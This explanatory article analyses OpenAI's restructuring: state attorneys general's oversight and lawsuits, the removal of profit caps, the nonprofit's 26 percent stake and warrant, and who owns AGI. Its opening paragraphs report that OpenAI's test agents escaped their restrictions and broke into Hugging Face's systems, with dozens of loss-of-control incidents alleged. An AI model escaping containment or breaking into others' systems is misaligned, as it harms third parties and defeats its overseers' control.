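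The harder test had come in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models involved were experimental, and a power to halt releases does not help when harm happens during testing. The relevant power was the committee's broader authority to review how OpenAI develops its models. The most important thing for Jennings to find out is probably whether the committee knew about the risks of these tests and, if so, what it did.

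*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November, the day before Jennings won re-election, that her department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena demands information without accusing the recipient of wrongdoing. But Jennings already had a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's executives, so her decision to issue one suggests that she did not think the meetings would tell her enough.

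Bonta had served his own subpoena on 30 September, and on 16 November he went further and sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was tightening those controls and adding monitoring, and that the July incident had not affected customer data or services.

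Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the surrender of any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The critics warned in May 2025 that attorneys general would have little direct authority over a PBC. They were right about enforcing its duty to the mission, but Bonta could sue the PBC without relying on that duty because the laws he is using apply to ordinary businesses.

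Jennings may need the nonprofit to have control because her particular authority is over the nonprofit. The October terms make its directors responsible for overseeing the safety of the company's work. If her investigation finds that they ignored warnings about the tests, she could sue them for failing the charity without having to prove that OpenAI misled any customer.

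## What the nonprofit would own after the profit caps went

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI also proposed to swap the nonprofit's financial rights in the business for ordinary shares, but it did not say how many. Jennings therefore had to decide whether the charity would get a fair price for those rights.

Altman called the swap a change of structure and "not a sale". Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the letter to Bonta, the company's lawyers wrote that the charitable assets the nonprofit would be swapping were principally two stakes in the operating company. The nonprofit had received a capped stake in 2019 in return for assets it transferred to the business, at a price based on an independent valuation. It also held a residual stake, the right to everything left over once investors and employees had reached their caps. Whatever OpenAI calls the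 transaction, a charity that hands over its main assets should get equal value back, and Taylor had promised this in October 2024.

### How the caps worked

When it created the caps, OpenAI (2019) said it would agree on a maximum return with each investor in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It predicted that, if it succeeded, the returns beyond the caps would be orders of magnitude larger than what it owed investors and staff.

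As a simplified example, suppose the investors' caps add up to $100 billion, an invented figure. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets nothing until investors have received that much, and then it gets every further dollar. With 26 percent of ordinary shares, the stake it ended up with, it gets 26 cents of every dollar from the start.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part with a $100 billion cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent of shares |
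|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If V is the total in billions of dollars, the nonprofit gets V − 100 under the cap and 0.26V with shares. The two are equal when 0.74V = 100, or at a total of about $135 billion. The nonprofit does better with shares below that total and with the cap above it.

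The real caps probably totaled far more than $100 billion, which would raise the break-even point proportionally. If they totaled $1 trillion, it would be about $1.35 trillion. The cap multiple also varied. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online collection of disclosures by OpenAI and the press, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would make them about six times as large in a decade. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change.

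The example also leaves out employees' capped interests and the nonprofit's own capped stake, which Reuters put at about 2 percent in 2023. Each new investor brought a new cap, so the total of the caps grew as OpenAI raised money. Ordinary shares have a similar weakness, because the nonprofit's 26 percent shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others.

### The argument over ordinary shares

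OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". They also pointed to better-funded rivals. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman added that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies. That seems plausible, because a founder offered capped OpenAI stock for a company would have to work out both what OpenAI was worth and where the cap lay.

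Altman also argued that competition had made the caps outdated. This assumes that if many companies share the profits, none is likely to earn enough for the caps to matter. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* replied that if the caps mattered only when OpenAI did extremely well, investors would hardly have fought to remove them unless they saw a real chance of that.

The reply is convincing about investors' motives, but it probably overstates how well OpenAI had to do for the caps to matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Microsoft had invested $11.6 billion and valued its stake after the recapitalization at $135 billion. With a cap of nine times, the top of Altman's "single digits", that investment could have returned at most about $104 billion. Microsoft's caps are not public, and some of its earlier money may have had higher ones. But if they were close to nine times,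 they would already have limited Microsoft's return at OpenAI's 2025 valuation.

Low caps would strengthen OpenAI's case that capping profits made it harder to raise money. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist whom Obsolete quotes, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. His argument is good for a cap of 100 times, but much weaker for a cap of nine. Low caps would also make the nonprofit's loss bigger, since it would have received the money above them.

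OpenAI's best answer is that ordinary shares would help the business grow, and a smaller part of a much larger total could be worth more to the nonprofit. In the simplified example, a capped company that returned $500 billion would give the nonprofit $400 billion. With 26 percent of the shares, the nonprofit would get the same amount only if the company returned about $1.54 trillion, about three times as much.

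The critics cared most about the extreme cases. Obsolete used estimates by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, to put OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI. Under the caps, Microsoft would get less than 1 percent of that and the nonprofit would get the overwhelming majority. By comparison, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, but OpenAI created the caps for outcomes of roughly this kind.

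In its May letter, Not For Private Gain wrote that dropping the caps and the promise about AGI would move "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. It still devoted nearly all of the letter to control, because it thought a legally enforceable duty to the mission mattered more.

### How Jennings reviewed the price

Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company for the independent valuation she was planning in May, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. This gave her a check on OpenAI's figures, since the advisers OpenAI cites for the final terms worked for the nonprofit's board.

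The residual stake must have been very hard to value, because so much of its worth depended on unlikely events. Under the same invented $100 billion cap, if OpenAI had a 90 percent chance of returning $150 billion and a 10 percent chance of returning $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $235 billion on average. If the chance of the large outcome were 5 percent instead, the average would fall to about $143 billion. The same change would lower the value of a 26 percent shareholding by only about $24 billion. Two reasonable analysts could easily disagree about whether such a chance is 5 or 10 percent, and the residual stake had no market price against which to check their estimates.

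Some critics thought the nonprofit should get well over 26 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would leave it with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz wrote that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He also thought that control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, as Obsolete reported. The argument from control is the weaker of the two, because the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors and should not be fully compensated for control it only partly gave up. The argument from profit interests may be right, but nobody outside the talks can check it because OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the caps.

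In its October announcement, the Delaware Department of Justice called Jennings's review rigorous and listed fair treatment of the nonprofit as the third of her concerns. The announcement did not include a valuation or the size of the nonprofit's stake, or say whether Moelis had judged the price fair. Jennings does not appear to have published Moelis's analysis since.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, and they warned that a court or another regulator could order OpenAI to hand over more shares. They did not mention Moelis, which was independent of OpenAI and analyzed the deal, but they are right that there is no public confirmation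 that the value was fair. Jennings's decision not to object shows that she could accept the price, but an official weighing the prospect of a long lawsuit might accept an unfair price.

### What the nonprofit received

In January 2025, while OpenAI was still pursuing its December plan, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's stake would be worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. In February, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid OpenAI's lawyers dismissed as a sham.

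OpenAI gave its first official figure for the nonprofit's stake on 11 September, when Taylor's (2025) *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* said it "would exceed $100 billion". Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject it. The final stake, announced on 28 October, was 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

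Obsolete attributed the size of the $130 billion stake to OpenAI's soaring valuation, which explains only part of the increase since January. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, a stake of 9 to 19 percent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The nonprofit therefore got at least $35 billion more because its percentage went up. Jennings and Bonta may have helped raise the percentage, though neither has claimed to, and Musk's bid had also made $30 billion look very low.

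The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the nonprofit gets more shares the higher the price is above that level. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion. The Information, quoted in Obsolete, reported that the warrant could then bring the nonprofit shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This restores some of what the nonprofit lost when the caps were removed, though the gap in the simplified example was $3.6 trillion at a $5 trillion valuation.

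Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needed caution. That concern seems a little overstated. By OpenAI's account, the warrant depends on the share price when the 15 years are up, so the nonprofit gains nothing extra from it if the price reaches that level early. The nonprofit does have a reason to want a high price at the end, as any large shareholder would.

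OpenAI did not disclose the warrant's value in 2025, but a tax filing has since provided an estimate. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes its report. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights, presumably the warrant, to about $26.8 billion in shares. If the equity was still 26 percent of the company, the two together were worth about as much as a 31 percent stake, which is better than the headline figure but still far below what Mowshowitz thought fair.

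Very little of this wealth is cash. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. According to ifeng's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, the nonprofit approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars. Taylor had announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks, without a timetable.

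To spend on that scale, the nonprofit will probably have to sell shares. Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could sell all of them and still appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from a separate class of stock. But selling would weaken its control somewhat, since it needs votes from ordinary shares to stop other shareholders from removing a director.

### Who would own AGI

Under the old structure, AGI was supposed to belong to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some earlier technology to pay for building AGI, but would refuse any license that conflicted with the mission. Altman did not mention the nonprofit's claim to AGI in his May 2025 letter. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit would lose that claim by default.

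Fortune reported that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology now covers AGI and lasts through 2032, and that an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Jennings obtained a promise that the nonprofit could use the PBC's research, intellectual property and AI models to advance the mission, with help from the PBC's employees. This could be worth a lot. For instance, a charity that funds medical research could use OpenAI's best models in that research.

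But someone with access to a technology can only use it, while an owner can decide that nobody should sell it. Not For Private Gain called the loss of ownership "poignant", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of selling shares to the public. That is probably why Jennings and Bonta did not secure ownership for the nonprofit.
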